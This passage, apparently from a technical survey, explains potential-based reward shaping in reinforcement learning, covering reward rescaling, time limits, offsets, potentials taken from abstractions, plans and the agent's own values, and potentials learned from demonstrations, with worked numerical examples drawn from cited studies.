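If the program has rescored only some of the moves, the window can mix rewards from different versions of the potential. With the original reward for the first move and the recomputed one for the second, the sum is 2 + 4 = 6. The end potentials are now 2 and 9, so the sum should be 7. It is 1 too low because the first reward uses the old potential of s₁, which was 4, and the second uses the new one, which is 5. λ-returns, which average over windows of many lengths, need the rewards in each window to come from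 the same version.

When used consistently, longer windows reduce the moving-target problem, because only the last state's value comes from the critic. A return that runs to the end of the episode contains no estimate. But in a replay buffer, the later moves in a long window were chosen by an older policy, which can also make the critic's estimates less accurate.

### Rescaled and clipped rewards

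Dividing every reward by the same constant is harmless. Many programs instead divide by a running estimate of how much the rewards vary, and this estimate changes during training. If c_k is the divisor at step k, the shaping reward is

[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] / c_k

The program divides a state's potential by one number when the agent arrives and by another when it leaves. This is the same error as fading a shaping weight without pairing it. If the divisor grows from 1 to 1.1 while the agent is in a state with potential 50, the agent gains 50 on arrival (before discounting) but loses only about 45.5 on departure. The error is tiny once the estimate has settled, but it can be large early in training or when the agent first finds a big task reward. The program would avoid it by dividing the potential itself once on each arrival and using the result for both moves.

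Some programs also subtract a running average from every reward. This adds a penalty or bonus to each step, so it can change the best policy in any task where the agent influences how long an episode lasts.

Clipping can do more damage. Programs for Atari games commonly clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which would turn the example's original shaping rewards of 2, 2 and −6 into 1, 1 and −1. Their sum would change from −2 to 1 because clipping removes most of the final negative reward. The program can avoid this by clipping the task reward before adding the shaping reward.

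Bahrpeyma recommends monitoring the task reward and the shaping reward separately. Their sum can look stable even when the shaping reward has become much larger or smaller than the task reward.

### When time runs out

An episode can end because the task is over or because the programmer stopped it. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a standard interface for test environments, calls the first termination and the second truncation. If a race ends after a fixed number of laps, the agent should plan for exactly that number, but if the experiment merely ran out of time, the agent should drive as though the race would continue. After termination there is no more reward, so the target has no next-state value. After truncation, the learner should still bootstrap by adding the estimated value of the last state.

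In experiments without shaping, treating a time limit as a true ending has hurt learning. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that an agent that did this in a grid world with two goals failed to learn the best policy for unlimited time. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at the time limit in simulated locomotion, especially in two tasks where agents often reach it.

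Shaping also requires choosing a potential for the last state of an episode. Suppose a time limit cuts off an episode as the agent moves from s to s', with no task reward on that move and γ = 0.9. The potential of s is 5 and the ordinary potential of s' is 10. Without shaping, continuing from s' would be worth 20, so a critic trained on shaped rewards should value s' at 20 − 10 = 10. The correct target for s is the unshaped target minus the potential of s, which is 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13.

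| Learner at the time limit | Potential used for s' | Target | Correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not bootstrap | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Does not bootstrap | 10 | 9 − 5 = 4 | −5 |
| Bootstraps | 0 | 0 − 5 + 9 = 4 | 13 |
| Bootstraps | 10 | 9 − 5 + 9 = 13 | 13 |

Grześ's rule that the potential must be zero at a time limit is therefore right for a learner that treats the limit as a true ending. Such a learner also needs to know how much time is left, since the same state is worth less near the limit. If the learner bootstraps at the limit, setting the potential to zero makes the target too low by γΦ(s'), which is 9 here. This gives the agent a reason to avoid states with high potential near the limit. If the learner doesn't bootstrap and the potential keeps its ordinary value, the target is too high by the same amount.

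The layout of the buffer can cause a further mistake. *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on fast code for these calculations, explains that the entry after a cut-off move belongs to the next episode, so its value can't stand in for the value of continuing. Likewise, a program that reads Φ(s') from that entry would use the potential of the new episode's first state.

### A constant that should not matter

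In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the potential of every state changes all returns from a given state equally, so it has no effect on which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko found that it can nonetheless decide whether an agent learns anything within its training budget. Their offset, b/(γ − 1), adds b to the reward for every ordinary step and b/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last. They derive the best b from the first update. If Q₀ is the initial value and r the task reward for an ordinary step, the choice

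b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

makes the shaping reward alone determine whether an action's value first rises or falls.

The experiments used tabular Q-learning in a grid world and a deep Q-network in two control tasks. In the grid world, the potential measured closeness to the goal, γ was 0.95, and episodes stopped after 250 steps. In cart-pole, the potential increased as the pole became more upright, and in Mountain Car it was the car's speed. Both control tasks used γ = 0.99.

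| Task | Task reward per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0, and 1 at the goal | Only the predicted offset led to the best policy within 250,000 steps |
| Grid world | −1 | Only the predicted offset sped up learning, and its runs either converged quickly or not at all |
| Cart-pole | 1 | With b at or below 0, agents learned faster and better than without shaping; with b above 0, performance stayed near zero |
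| Mountain Car | −1 | Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 did best |

The first grid world was very sensitive to the offset b. The predicted offsets are −0.05, 0 and 0.05 for initial values of −1, 0 and 1. Using the wrong one of these prevented any improvement during training, even though the potential was a perfect guide to the goal.

The failed runs in the second grid world show how an offset interacts with a time limit. With Q₀ = 0, the predicted b is 1, which adds 20 to the last step of every episode, including those that the time limit cuts off. Some agents kept returning to the square where time had once run out. Each grid-world result averages only five runs, so these failures make the averages unreliable. Müller and Kudenko did not see the problem in the control tasks, where they ran each setting ten times.

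The control tasks confirm that the offset matters for neural networks, but they don't show why. With γ = 0.99, an offset of b = 1 adds 100 to the reward at the last step, and b = −1 subtracts 100. In cart-pole, an episode that ends early is a failure, and the offsets that worked either penalised endings or didn't change their reward. In Mountain Car, reaching the goal ends the episode, and the best offset rewarded endings. The formula predicts the same signs, so these tests can't show whether the offset helped by better matching the initial values or simply by pushing the agent towards or away from ending the episode. The first grid world is a cleaner test because its step reward is zero and the predicted offsets are small.

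The terminal correction also distinguishes this method from adding a constant to every reward. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues (2022) had shifted all rewards equally, including the last, which can change the best policy in tasks where episodes end.

### How large the potential can be

The scale of the potential also has limits. The shaped reward for moving into the goal is the goal's task reward minus the potential of the previous state. If the task reward is 1 and that potential is 3, the shaped reward is −2, so an agent whose values start at zero at first learns to avoid the move it should repeat. For values that start at zero and a task reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, Müller and Kudenko conclude that all potentials should lie between 0 and 1.

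If reaching the goal gives no more reward than any other step, no scale meets their conditions. A potential can guide the agent towards the goal, but the task reward has to provide the incentive to end the episode there rather than elsewhere.

### Progress too small to reward

Müller and Kudenko also work out how small a step forward must be before discounting makes its shaping reward negative. From a state with a positive potential, a rise earns a positive shaping reward only if it is larger than

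(1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s)

With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, the potential has to rise by more than 0.505 in one step for the shaping reward to be positive, so smaller steps forward are penalized. If potentials are negative, small steps backwards earn a reward. Going from −50 to −50.4 earns 0.99 × (−50.4) + 50, or about 0.1.

A continuous potential can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so some steps will always fall below the threshold. Many steps may do so in physical control tasks, where each step changes the state only slightly. The threshold grows with the size of the potential, so a positive potential is most likely to mislead near the goal and a negative one far from it. The paper's text reverses this, but its formula for positive potentials clearly supports the version given here. The argument uses only the ordinary Q-learning update, so it applies to tables as well as neural networks.

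Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using the potential as an exponent. If the new potential is 32 to the power of Φ(s), a rise of δ in Φ gives a shaping reward of

32^Φ(s) × (γ × 32^δ − 1)

The sign now depends only on δ, not on the state. If Φ runs from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, any rise in Φ above about 0.003 earns a positive reward. This works as intended only if the offset also matches the initial values and the step reward. The benefit has been derived but not measured, because all the main experiments used exponential potentials and none compared them with ordinary ones.

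These calculations assume a fixed potential and known initial values. An untrained network gave values between about −1 and 1 in both control tasks, and its values for states the agent has never visited can shift while it learns about others. Changing the potential during training makes it even harder to match the potential to the agent's values, because the agent has partly learned those values under the old potential. For example, raising every non-terminal potential by 5 leaves the ranking of those states unchanged, but at γ = 0.99 it lowers the reward for each ordinary step by 0.05 and for the last step by 5. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a program could adjust the base of the exponent as it observes smaller steps, but they do not explain how to do this without making the agent's existing values a poor starting point.

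## How are potentials computed from simplified models, plans and the agent's own values?

The right scale and offset help little if the potential ranks states badly. The optimal value function V* gives the best ranking, but a designer who had V* would already have solved the task. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that are easier to compute, using a simplified model of the task, a plan, or the agent's own unfinished value estimates.

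### What the optimal values do as a potential

If Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[R + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is known as the advantage of the action. It is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one.

Take four rooms in a row, A, B, C and D, followed by a goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, all other moves give 0, and γ is 0.9. The optimal values of the rooms are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An agent in room B has three choices:

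| Choice in room B | Calculation | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move on to C | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.081 |
| Go back to A | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 | −0.154 |

The last move, from D to the goal, also earns 1 − 1 = 0, because the goal has a potential of zero.

A potential that only approximates V* can also help, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. The first concerns value iteration, in which a program that knows the transition law repeatedly sweeps through the states, recomputing each state's value from the values of its successors. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If a potential cuts the largest starting error from 1 to 0.1, then with γ = 0.9 the program needs about 22 fewer sweeps to guarantee the same accuracy.

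That reduces computation but not the amount of experience the agent needs. The second reason applies to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. These methods usually subtract a baseline from each return to estimate how good an action was, and a baseline close to the true value makes the estimate less noisy. Canonaco and colleagues prove that shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the baseline. A potential from a simplified model can therefore provide a good baseline before the agent has any data.

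### Solving a smaller problem first

A state abstraction assigns each detailed state s to a coarse state z(s), such as the room that contains the agent. The designer writes down a small decision process over the coarse states, a program solves it, and the potential is the coarse solution:

Φ(s) = V̄*(z(s))

For many tasks, describing a simpler version is easier than rating states by hand. In *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, Marthi (2007) presents a method that is given a set of coarse states and a set of actions that each span several moves, and builds a shaped reward by solving the resulting simplified model. He reports significantly faster learning.

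All the squares in a room have the same potential, so the agent can learn from it which door to take but not where the door is. Canonaco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 per room and 0.98 per move in a grid of eight rooms. With these and the room values above, each move inside room B gives a shaping reward of −0.02 × 0.81, or about −0.016, and stepping through the door to C gives 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.81, or about 0.072. The two discount factors agree only for rooms that take about five moves to cross. In larger rooms, the coarse model makes the goal look closer than it is.

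Marek Grześ and Daniel Kudenko did without a model in work published between 2008 and 2010. Their agent learns the coarse values from the same experience that trains its detailed table. Badnava and Mozayani (2017), in *A new Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning Agent*, give the update as

V(z) ← (1 − α_v)V(z) + α_v[r_v + γ_v^t V(z')]

where z' is the next coarse state, r_v is the reward for the coarse move, t is the number of ordinary moves it took, and α_v and γ_v are the coarse learner's own learning rate and discount factor. The shaping reward is γ_vV(z') − V(z).

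Coarse values spread faster because there are fewer of them. In the 25-square corridor, an ordinary Q-table needs 24 successes to pass value back to the first move. If a coarse learner groups the squares into five blocks, value reaches the first block at the fifth success. The early estimates are crude, but the detailed table keeps learning and eventually corrects them.

The guarantee holds only if γ_v in the shaping reward equals the agent's own γ. The coarse values also change while the agent moves, so the program has to store each one when the agent arrives at a state, as matched pairing requires.

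### What a wrong model costs

Suppose the coarse model of the four rooms contains a door from A straight to the goal that doesn't exist. Solving the model gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.9, while the values of C and D don't change. In B, going back to A gives a shaping reward of 0 and moving on to C gives −0.09, so the agent heads the wrong way. In A, each attempt to use the missing door gives −0.1. Trying forever gives a total of −1, while walking to the goal gives 0.729 − 1 = −0.271, so the false door delays the agent but can't keep it in A permanently.

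In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) tested errors of this kind in an eight-room grid. They first added an impossible passage from one room to the goal, then a second impossible passage into that room from another room. Each error slowed learning further, but Q-learning still reached the right policy, and even the worst model helped more than uninformed exploration.

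The method orders several models from coarse to fine, for instance a map of rooms, then a grid, then a continuous simulation. The program solves the coarsest first and uses each solution as the potential for the next model. It needs to know which states correspond between neighbouring levels, but not which actions do. In the eight-room grid, ordinary Q-learning did not converge in a reasonable time. The shaped agent converged, and did so faster than Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm with a proven limit on its learning time. The comparison averaged ten runs and included the steps the shaped agent spent training on the coarse model. In a smaller four-room grid, all the methods learned fairly easily.

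Cipollone and colleagues also bound the task value an agent could lose by following the policy that is best for the shaped problem. For a task with a single reward of 1 at the goal, the loss is at most

2N(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)²

Here N is the number of coarse states, and ν measures how much the true value varies among the squares where an agent can enter one region from another. It is zero if a single door connects each pair of rooms. The term ε measures how differently the two policies move between regions. With eight rooms and γ = 0.98, the bound is 40,000 times (ε + γν). Since no policy can lose more than 1 in such a task, the bound is informative only if ε + γν is below 0.000025. A designer can use the bound to see what makes an abstraction good, but not to check whether a particular one is good enough.

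### A dispute about endings

The loss exists because Cipollone and colleagues deliberately break the rule that terminal potentials must be zero. If time runs out before the agent reaches the goal, a terminal potential of zero makes the shaped return −Φ(s₀), whether the agent stopped one square from the goal or never left the first room. If the last state keeps its ordinary potential, an agent that got closer gets a higher return. In the eight-room grid, agents learned noticeably faster this way.

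The price is that the shaped problem may have a different optimal policy. The researchers therefore train two learners on the same moves. One receives the shaped reward and chooses all the actions, and the other receives only the task reward and supplies the final policy. The second learner converges to the optimum of the original task if its algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions another policy chose, and if every action always has some chance of being tried. (A single learner that bootstraps at the time limit could also keep the ordinary potential there without bias.)

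Canonaco and colleagues object that training two learners doubles the computation. They prove that in goal-reaching tasks the leftover potential doesn't change the ranking of policies that reach the goal within the time limit, so a single shaped learner is enough. In the eight-room task, with at most 70 moves per episode, their single learner outperformed the two-learner method.

The proof assumes that the potential is highest at the goal, and the theorem doesn't cover policies that reach the goal only some of the time. Suppose discounting is negligible and the goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of 1. One policy succeeds in 50% of episodes and otherwise stops in a room with potential 0. Another succeeds in 40% and otherwise stops in a room with potential 0.5. Ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for both, the first earns 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the second earns 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 ×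 0.5 = 1.1, so the policy that succeeds less often earns more. The second learner may still be worth using early in training, when most policies fail often.

For tasks without a single goal, Canonaco and colleagues prove that the optimal policy survives if episodes are long enough:

H > log_γ [gap / (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ))]

Here H is the episode length, the gap is the difference in expected return between the best and second-best policies, potentials lie between 0 and Φ_max, and task rewards lie between 0 and R_max. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1, Φ_max = 10 and R_max = 1, episodes must last about 697 moves to meet the condition. Designers rarely know the gap, so they can seldom check whether the condition holds.

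### Atari games without the enemies

Canonaco and colleagues also built abstractions of three Atari games by leaving out the parts that were hard to model. They trained a simple network on the console's 128 bytes of memory, with and without shaping, and compared it with a standard convolutional network trained on the screen images. Each result is the average of ten runs.

| Game | Simplified model | Result with shaping |
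|---|---|---|
| Freeway, crossing a busy road | An empty road with 177 positions | Faster than the simple network alone, but below the image network at the end |
| Q\*Bert, colouring tiles by jumping on them | The tiles without enemies, about 1.17 million states | Matched the image network with about a quarter of the experience |
| Venture, collecting treasure from rooms | The main hall without monsters, about 107,000 states | Best of the three by a wide margin |

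Shaping helped most in Venture, where an agent has to make a long series of moves before it scores. The researchers didn't extend that model to the treasure rooms, where the monsters are so aggressive that the best route depends on their positions. A potential that ignored the monsters made performance worse.

The programs depart from the formula, so these are not clean tests of potential-based shaping. In Q\*Bert, the shaping reward is zero whenever the agent stays on its tile, which removes the small penalty for waiting. The best moves also earn zero, so the reward no longer separates them from standing still. The program then raises the reward for a best move from 0 to 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and potentials of at most 1, an agent that steps to an already coloured tile and back loses at most about 0.02 on the first move and gains 0.1 on the second. It can therefore collect net reward by going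 back and forth, much as in the bicycle example. Steady progress earns more in this game, which may be why the change did no visible harm. In Venture, the program drops the shaping reward whenever the agent stands still or leaves the modelled area, so some potentials enter the sum and are never cancelled.

### Following a plan

A planner can also supply the potential. According to Badnava and Mozayani's summary, Grześ and Kudenko's 2008 plan-based shaping sets a state's potential to its position in a plan, Φ(s) = step(z), where z is the coarse state. An agent that moves from step 4 to step 5 receives a shaping reward of about 1.

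The formula is ambiguous if a plan visits the same place twice. Imagine a plan that starts in a hall (step 0), fetches a key from a storeroom (step 1), returns to the hall (step 2) and opens a vault (step 3). If the potential depends only on the agent's location, the hall needs a single number, and both candidates fail. Without discounting, the shaping rewards are:

| Move | Hall fixed at 0 | Hall fixed at 2 | Potential uses the plan step |
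|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to storeroom | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Storeroom to hall | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hall to vault | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the hall's potential is 0, the agent loses reward for bringing the key back, and if it is 2, the agent loses reward for going to fetch the key. Only a potential that depends on the plan step rewards all three moves equally. The learner's state must also include the plan step, or the value it stores for the hall will average over two different potentials.

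Counting steps also works badly for long plans if the agent discounts. With γ = 0.99, each move at step k that doesn't complete the step gets a shaping reward of −0.01k. If every step takes ten moves, the first nine get −0.09k in total and the tenth gets 0.99 − 0.01k. The total is 0.99 − 0.1k, which is negative from step 10 onwards, even though the agent is following the plan perfectly. A potential of γ^n, where n is the number of moves still to go, avoids this. In a task with a single reward of 1, it equals V* up to a constant factor, so every correct move before the last gets a shaping reward of exactly zero.

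### Tasks written as automata

When a task is too complicated for a list of steps, designers can write it in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, such as "visit the first room before the second" or "if the door is open, go in". Many of these statements correspond to an automaton, a diagram of stages with arrows for the events that lead from one stage to the next. A program can treat the automaton as a small decision process, solve it, and use the value of each stage as its potential. If the stages form a single line, their values with γ = 0.9 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the same as for the row of rooms.

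Cipollone and colleagues combined an automaton with a map. A simulated robot had to go to the entrances of two rooms in turn, enter each room if its door was open, and interact with anyone inside. They joined the automaton to each of their models, so every state contained the robot's position and the stage of the task. The potential could therefore differ between two visits to the same spot without misleading the learner. The robot's state also included its heading and speed, so they replaced the Q-table with a deep Q-network and took the potential from the grid version of the task. In results averaged over five runs, the shaping gave useful guidance even though the robot earned its only task reward after completing the whole sequence.

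### The agent's own values as a potential

An agent that learns by Q-learning already has an estimate of V*, the largest Q-value in each state. In Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, Adamczyk and colleagues multiply that estimate by a fixed scale η and use it as the potential, Φ(s) = ηV(s). The target for an action becomes

r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s')

The program recomputes both potentials from the current estimates at every update. This requires changing one line of existing code.

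The proof of convergence asks what happens to two different Q-tables if a program applies this update to both. Suppose no entry differs by more than D. After the update, the term ηV(s) can contribute a difference of up to |η|D, and the next state's value up to γ(1 + η)D. The new tables therefore differ by at most

[|η| + γ(1 + η)]D

If the bracket is below 1, the tables move closer at every update, so every starting table ends at the same solution. This requires

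−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

At the solution, the agent's state values are V*/(1 + η). Taking the best action on both sides of the update and moving ηV(s) to the left shows that (1 + η)V satisfies the original task's Bellman equation, so it must equal V*. The potential therefore settles at η/(1 + η) times V*. (The paper's theorem omits the η in the numerator, but its proof includes it.) With η = 1 and original Q-values of 10 and 9 for two actions, the agent ends with 5 and 4. The state's value halves, but the gap between the actions is still 1, so the policy doesn't change.

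With γ = 0.99, η must stay below about 0.005, so the potential can reach only about 0.5% of V*. This limit is exact for an agent that alternates between two states and replaces its whole table at each update, because a larger η makes each correction overshoot by more than the last. But most learners move only part of the way towards a target at each update. Adamczyk and colleagues show that when an agent learns only state values, this kind of shaping has the same effect as dividing the task rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. In the two-state case with η = 2 and γ = 0.99, the agent converges with any learning rate below about a third. This may explain why large scales work in practice, but it is not a proof for neural networks.

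In a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, a scale about three times the proven limit cut full-table updates by roughly 20%. The researchers then tested the method on 40 Atari games with a deep Q-network, using γ = 0.99, 10 million steps and five runs per setting. They tried six scales from 0.5 to 10, all at least a hundred times the proven limit. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human performance, and a scale of about 2 worked best overall.

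The results for individual games are weaker evidence, because the researchers picked the best of the six scales for each game after seeing the scores. With that scale, shaping improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubled it in 5, and lowered it in only 6. But if shaping made no difference, the unshaped agent would still have the best score of the seven agents in about 6 of 40 games. The overall improvement and the largest gains are harder to explain by chance.

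Taking the potential from the current network worked far better than taking it from the target network, which updates more slowly. The researchers had expected the target network's steadier estimate to help. Shaping with a negative scale did worse than no shaping in every test with neural networks.

This method adds no outside knowledge. If a table starts at zero and the only reward is at the goal, the potential is zero everywhere until the agent first reaches the goal by chance. The potential can help spread information about the reward only after the agent has found it.

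Badnava and Mozayani compute the potential from the agent's past scores instead of its values. On moves that earn a task reward, the potential measures where the current episode's total reward lies between the worst and best totals so far. On all other moves it is zero. Learning improved in the game Breakout but only slightly in Pong. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the agent would have to add the potential back when choosing actions. The published algorithm omits this step.

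### Looking less far ahead

Even an agent with V* as its potential doesn't make full use of it. One step of lookahead would be enough to choose well, but the agent still has a discount factor close to 1 and goes on estimating distant consequences. In Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the agent instead plans over a shorter horizon and relies on a guess h of the optimal values for everything beyond it. The new reward and discount factor are

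r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s') and γ̃ = λγ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task. With λ = 0, the agent looks only one move ahead, so in room B it compares 0.81 for moving on, 0.729 for staying and 0.656 for going back. A larger λ gives more weight to the agent's own experience and less to the guess. With γ = 0.99, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 shortens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ̃), from 100 moves to about 17.

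Potential-based shaping for the discount factor λγ adds λγh(s') − h(s), which turns this reward into r + γh(s') − h(s). The method is therefore equivalent to adding the usual shaping reward for γ while the agent's discount factor is only λγ. The 1999 theorem requires the two discount factors to match, because otherwise the agent can collect leftover potential. Cheng and colleagues accept the resulting bias because the problem then takes less experience to solve, and they raise λ towards 1 during training to remove the bias.

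They split the agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. One is the regret from not yet having solved the shortened problem, and the other is the bias from solving the wrong problem. If h is within ε of V* everywhere, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)² × ε

With γ = 0.99, this is about 35ε for λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε for λ = 0, so a short horizon needs a very accurate guess.

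The direction of the errors also matters. The paper shows that the bias is much smaller if h is "improvable", which means that in every state, some action gives an immediate reward plus discounted h of the next state that is at least h of the current state. The true values of any policy, however poor, have this property. Guesses that are too optimistic may not, and a model that leaves out enemies or walls tends to produce such guesses. They can change the policy here as long as λ is below 1, whereas with potential-based shaping they only slow learning.

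A small example shows that a guess can help even when it comes from a poor policy. In a row of ten states, the agent starts near the left end, close to a small reward, and a larger total lies to the right behind a penalty. With λ = 0.5 and no guess, the agent goes left. If the guess h contains the values of a policy that moves at random, the agent goes right, because those values rise in the same direction as V*. If h contains the values of a policy that goes left, the agent goes left, even though that policy earns more from the start than random moves do. Raising λ to 1 makes the agent go right in this case too.

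The researchers also tested their method on simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a standard deep-learning algorithm, using 30 runs per setting. In a reaching task with a sparse reward, they built h from the arm's distance to its target. The agent with the shortened horizon learned quickly, while agents with ordinary potential-based shaping or no shaping struggled. In four tasks with frequent rewards, a network learned h from earlier agents' returns. The method clearly sped up learning in two of these, helped little in a third, and may have led to a worse policy in the fourth. Ordinary shaping with the same h did worse than no shaping.

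Cheng and colleagues attribute that last result partly to shaping changing the size of the values, to which soft actor-critic is very sensitive. Müller and Kudenko's later work on offsets supports this explanation but also suggests the comparison was uneven. Cheng and colleagues tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task and each guess, but they describe no tuning of the potential's scale or offset.

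The hopping task also shows that removing the bias can conflict with learning fast. The best schedule kept λ near 0.95 throughout, and performance fell when the researchers fixed λ above 0.98. Under that schedule, the problem the agent trained on never became the original one, so the theory does not guarantee an optimal policy for the task.

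## How are potentials learned from demonstrations?

A person who can't rate states or write down a simplified model may still be able to demonstrate the task. A demonstration records the states the person passed through, often with the action they took in each. Training an agent only to imitate, by choosing the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state, doesn't reward it for improving on the demonstrator. If the demonstrations supply a potential instead, the task reward still sets the goal, so the agent can surpass a poor demonstrator.

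### What imitation costs

Many systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty from the task return whenever the agent departs from the demonstrations. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, write this penalty as β times the squared difference between the agent's action and the demonstrated one. Suppose that in some state the task return of an action a is −(a − 1)², so the best action is 1, but the demonstrator chose 0. The agent then maximises

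−(a − 1)² − βa²

The maximum is at a = 1/(1 + β), so with β = 1 the agent settles on a = 0.5, however long it trains. Reducing β to zero during training removes this bias, but the designer has to decide how fast to reduce it.

The penalty also favors the average of demonstrations that disagree. If one person steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, driving straight into it gets the smallest penalty. A potential can instead be high for both actions and low for the one between them.

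### Similarity to a demonstrated state

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential over state-action pairs. For a pair (s,a), the program finds the nearest demonstrated state s_d in which the demonstrator took the same action, and computes

Φ(s,a) = exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d))

The matrix Σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance in each direction. With unit variance, the exponent is minus half the squared distance. The potential is then 1 at the demonstrated state, 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and about 0.000004 at distance 5.

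Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent moves from distance 2 to distance 1, taking the demonstrated action at both points. Its shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.607 − 0.135, or about 0.47. If nobody demonstrated its second action near the second point, the shaping reward is about −0.135.

Every demonstrated state-action pair has a potential of 1, whether it comes from the start of the task or the end, so an agent that follows the demonstration gets a shaping reward of −0.01 per move. A potential over states alone would lead the agent to the demonstrated path, but the action is needed to indicate which way to go along it.

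As with any potential-based advice, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) describes an implementation that initializes the Q-values to the potential. Because the potential is fixed before training, this has the same effect as shaping the reward and adding the potential back when choosing actions. It also avoids the problem of terminal potentials, since the target for the last move contains no next-state value.

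Far from the data, the potential is close to zero for every action, so the agent explores as if it had no advice. A wider Gaussian extends the advice to more distant states but makes it less precise. With a standard deviation of 3, the potential at distance 5 rises to 0.25, but at distance 1 it is 0.95, almost as high as at the demonstrated state.

More demonstrations don't always help. According to Suay and colleagues, the method works best with a small number of consistent demonstrations, and in cart-pole a single one was enough. This is probably because the formula uses the nearest match, so an extra demonstration can raise a potential but never lower it. If two people chose different actions in the same state, both actions have a potential of 1 there, and the advice no longer favours either.

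### Recovering the demonstrator's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Suay and colleagues used a version that needs no model of the transitions. It combines features of the state into a weighted sum,

R_IRL(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

and chooses the weights so that the trajectories this reward favours resemble the demonstrated ones. The result is one function that summarises all the demonstrations. It also gives a number to every state, including those far from the data, where nothing in the demonstrations checks whether the number is sensible.

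The method has a static and a dynamic form. The static form uses the recovered reward as the potential, Φ(s) = R_IRL(s). This potential depends only on the state and stays fixed, so the 1999 theorem applies without correction to the agent's choices, as long as terminal potentials are zero. Suay and colleagues don't mention this condition. It matters little in their maze test for agents that reach the goal, because there is no discounting and the goal is one small area. In their second test, a version of *Super Mario Bros*, γ is 0.9 and an episode can end in success, death or a timeout, so nonzero terminal potentials could make one ending look better than another.

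The dynamic form treats the recovered reward as advice and uses DPBA to learn a potential over state-action pairs from it. It therefore has the flaw that Behboudian and colleagues found in DPBA. The agent ends up maximising the task reward plus the recovered reward, so the demonstrator's habits become part of the goal.

For example, suppose the recovered reward in the Mario game is 1 per step in a part of the level where the demonstrator spent a lot of time. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 10. Finishing the level gives 1,024 points, but from 44 steps away that is also worth only about 10 after discounting. From further away, the agent would do better to stay.

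Suay and colleagues argued that poor demonstrations could not stop the agent from eventually learning the task, because shaping preserves the optimal policy. This guarantee holds for the static form when terminal potentials are zero, but not for the dynamic form. Adding back the current potential would restore the guarantee but could remove the benefit of good demonstrations.

### A maze and a platform game

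In the maze, the agent received a reward of −1 for each step, −10 for hitting a wall and +10 for reaching the goal. An episode ended after 6,000 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. One of the researchers recorded ten deliberately imperfect demonstrations, which took between 328 and 353 steps. The Mario agent received 27 variables describing its surroundings and played a new random level in each episode. The maze results are averages over 25 trials, and the Mario results are averages over ten.

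| Potential | First maze episode | Total over 150 maze episodes | Total over 20,000 Mario episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3,730 | −151,526 | 20.1 million |
| Similarity | −324 | −159,635 | 22.3 million |
| Recovered reward, static | −7,973 | −93,592 | 22.3 million |
| Recovered reward, dynamic | −3,494 | −113,689 | 25.7 million |

In the maze, the similarity potential gave the agent an excellent start, but its total was worse than that of the unshaped agent. Suay and colleagues saw the same pattern in another method that starts from demonstrated choices. They attribute it to the penalty for each step, which keeps lowering the values of the recommended actions, so the agent abandons them to try others. Scaling probably made this worse, because the researchers multiplied the shaping by 100. The recommended actions therefore started with values of up to 100, while a good route is worth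 about −200.

The static form had the worst first episode, with an average score of −7,973, but then learned fastest. An agent that wandered for 6,000 steps without touching a wall would score −6,000, so this agent hit walls roughly 200 times or more on average. This is possibly because a weighted sum of simple features can point towards the goal without accounting for the walls in between. The agent still passed the demonstrator's average score after 90 episodes, compared with 110 for the unshaped agent.

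In the Mario game, the dynamic form did best. It passed the demonstrator's average of 1,224 points after about 4,000 episodes, while the unshaped agent needed 11,000. Its final score of 1,399 was not significantly different from the unshaped agent's 1,410, so the missing guarantee did no visible harm. But this was an easy test, because the demonstrator was trying to win the same game, and rewarding the agent for playing like that person mostly encourages good play.

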